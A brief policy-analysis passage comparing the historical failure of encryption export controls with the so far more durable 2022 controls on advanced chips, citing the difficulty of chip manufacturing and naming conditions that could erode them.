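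Advanced chips are much harder to reproduce than encryption software. A few programmers could write a strong encryption program and run it on any personal computer, but making frontier chips takes Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and years of practice. Foreign supply undermined the encryption controls within a decade but has not yet undermined the 2022 chip controls. Those controls could become less effective if Chinese factories learned to make competitive chips in large numbers, or if developers found a way to train frontier models with far less compute.
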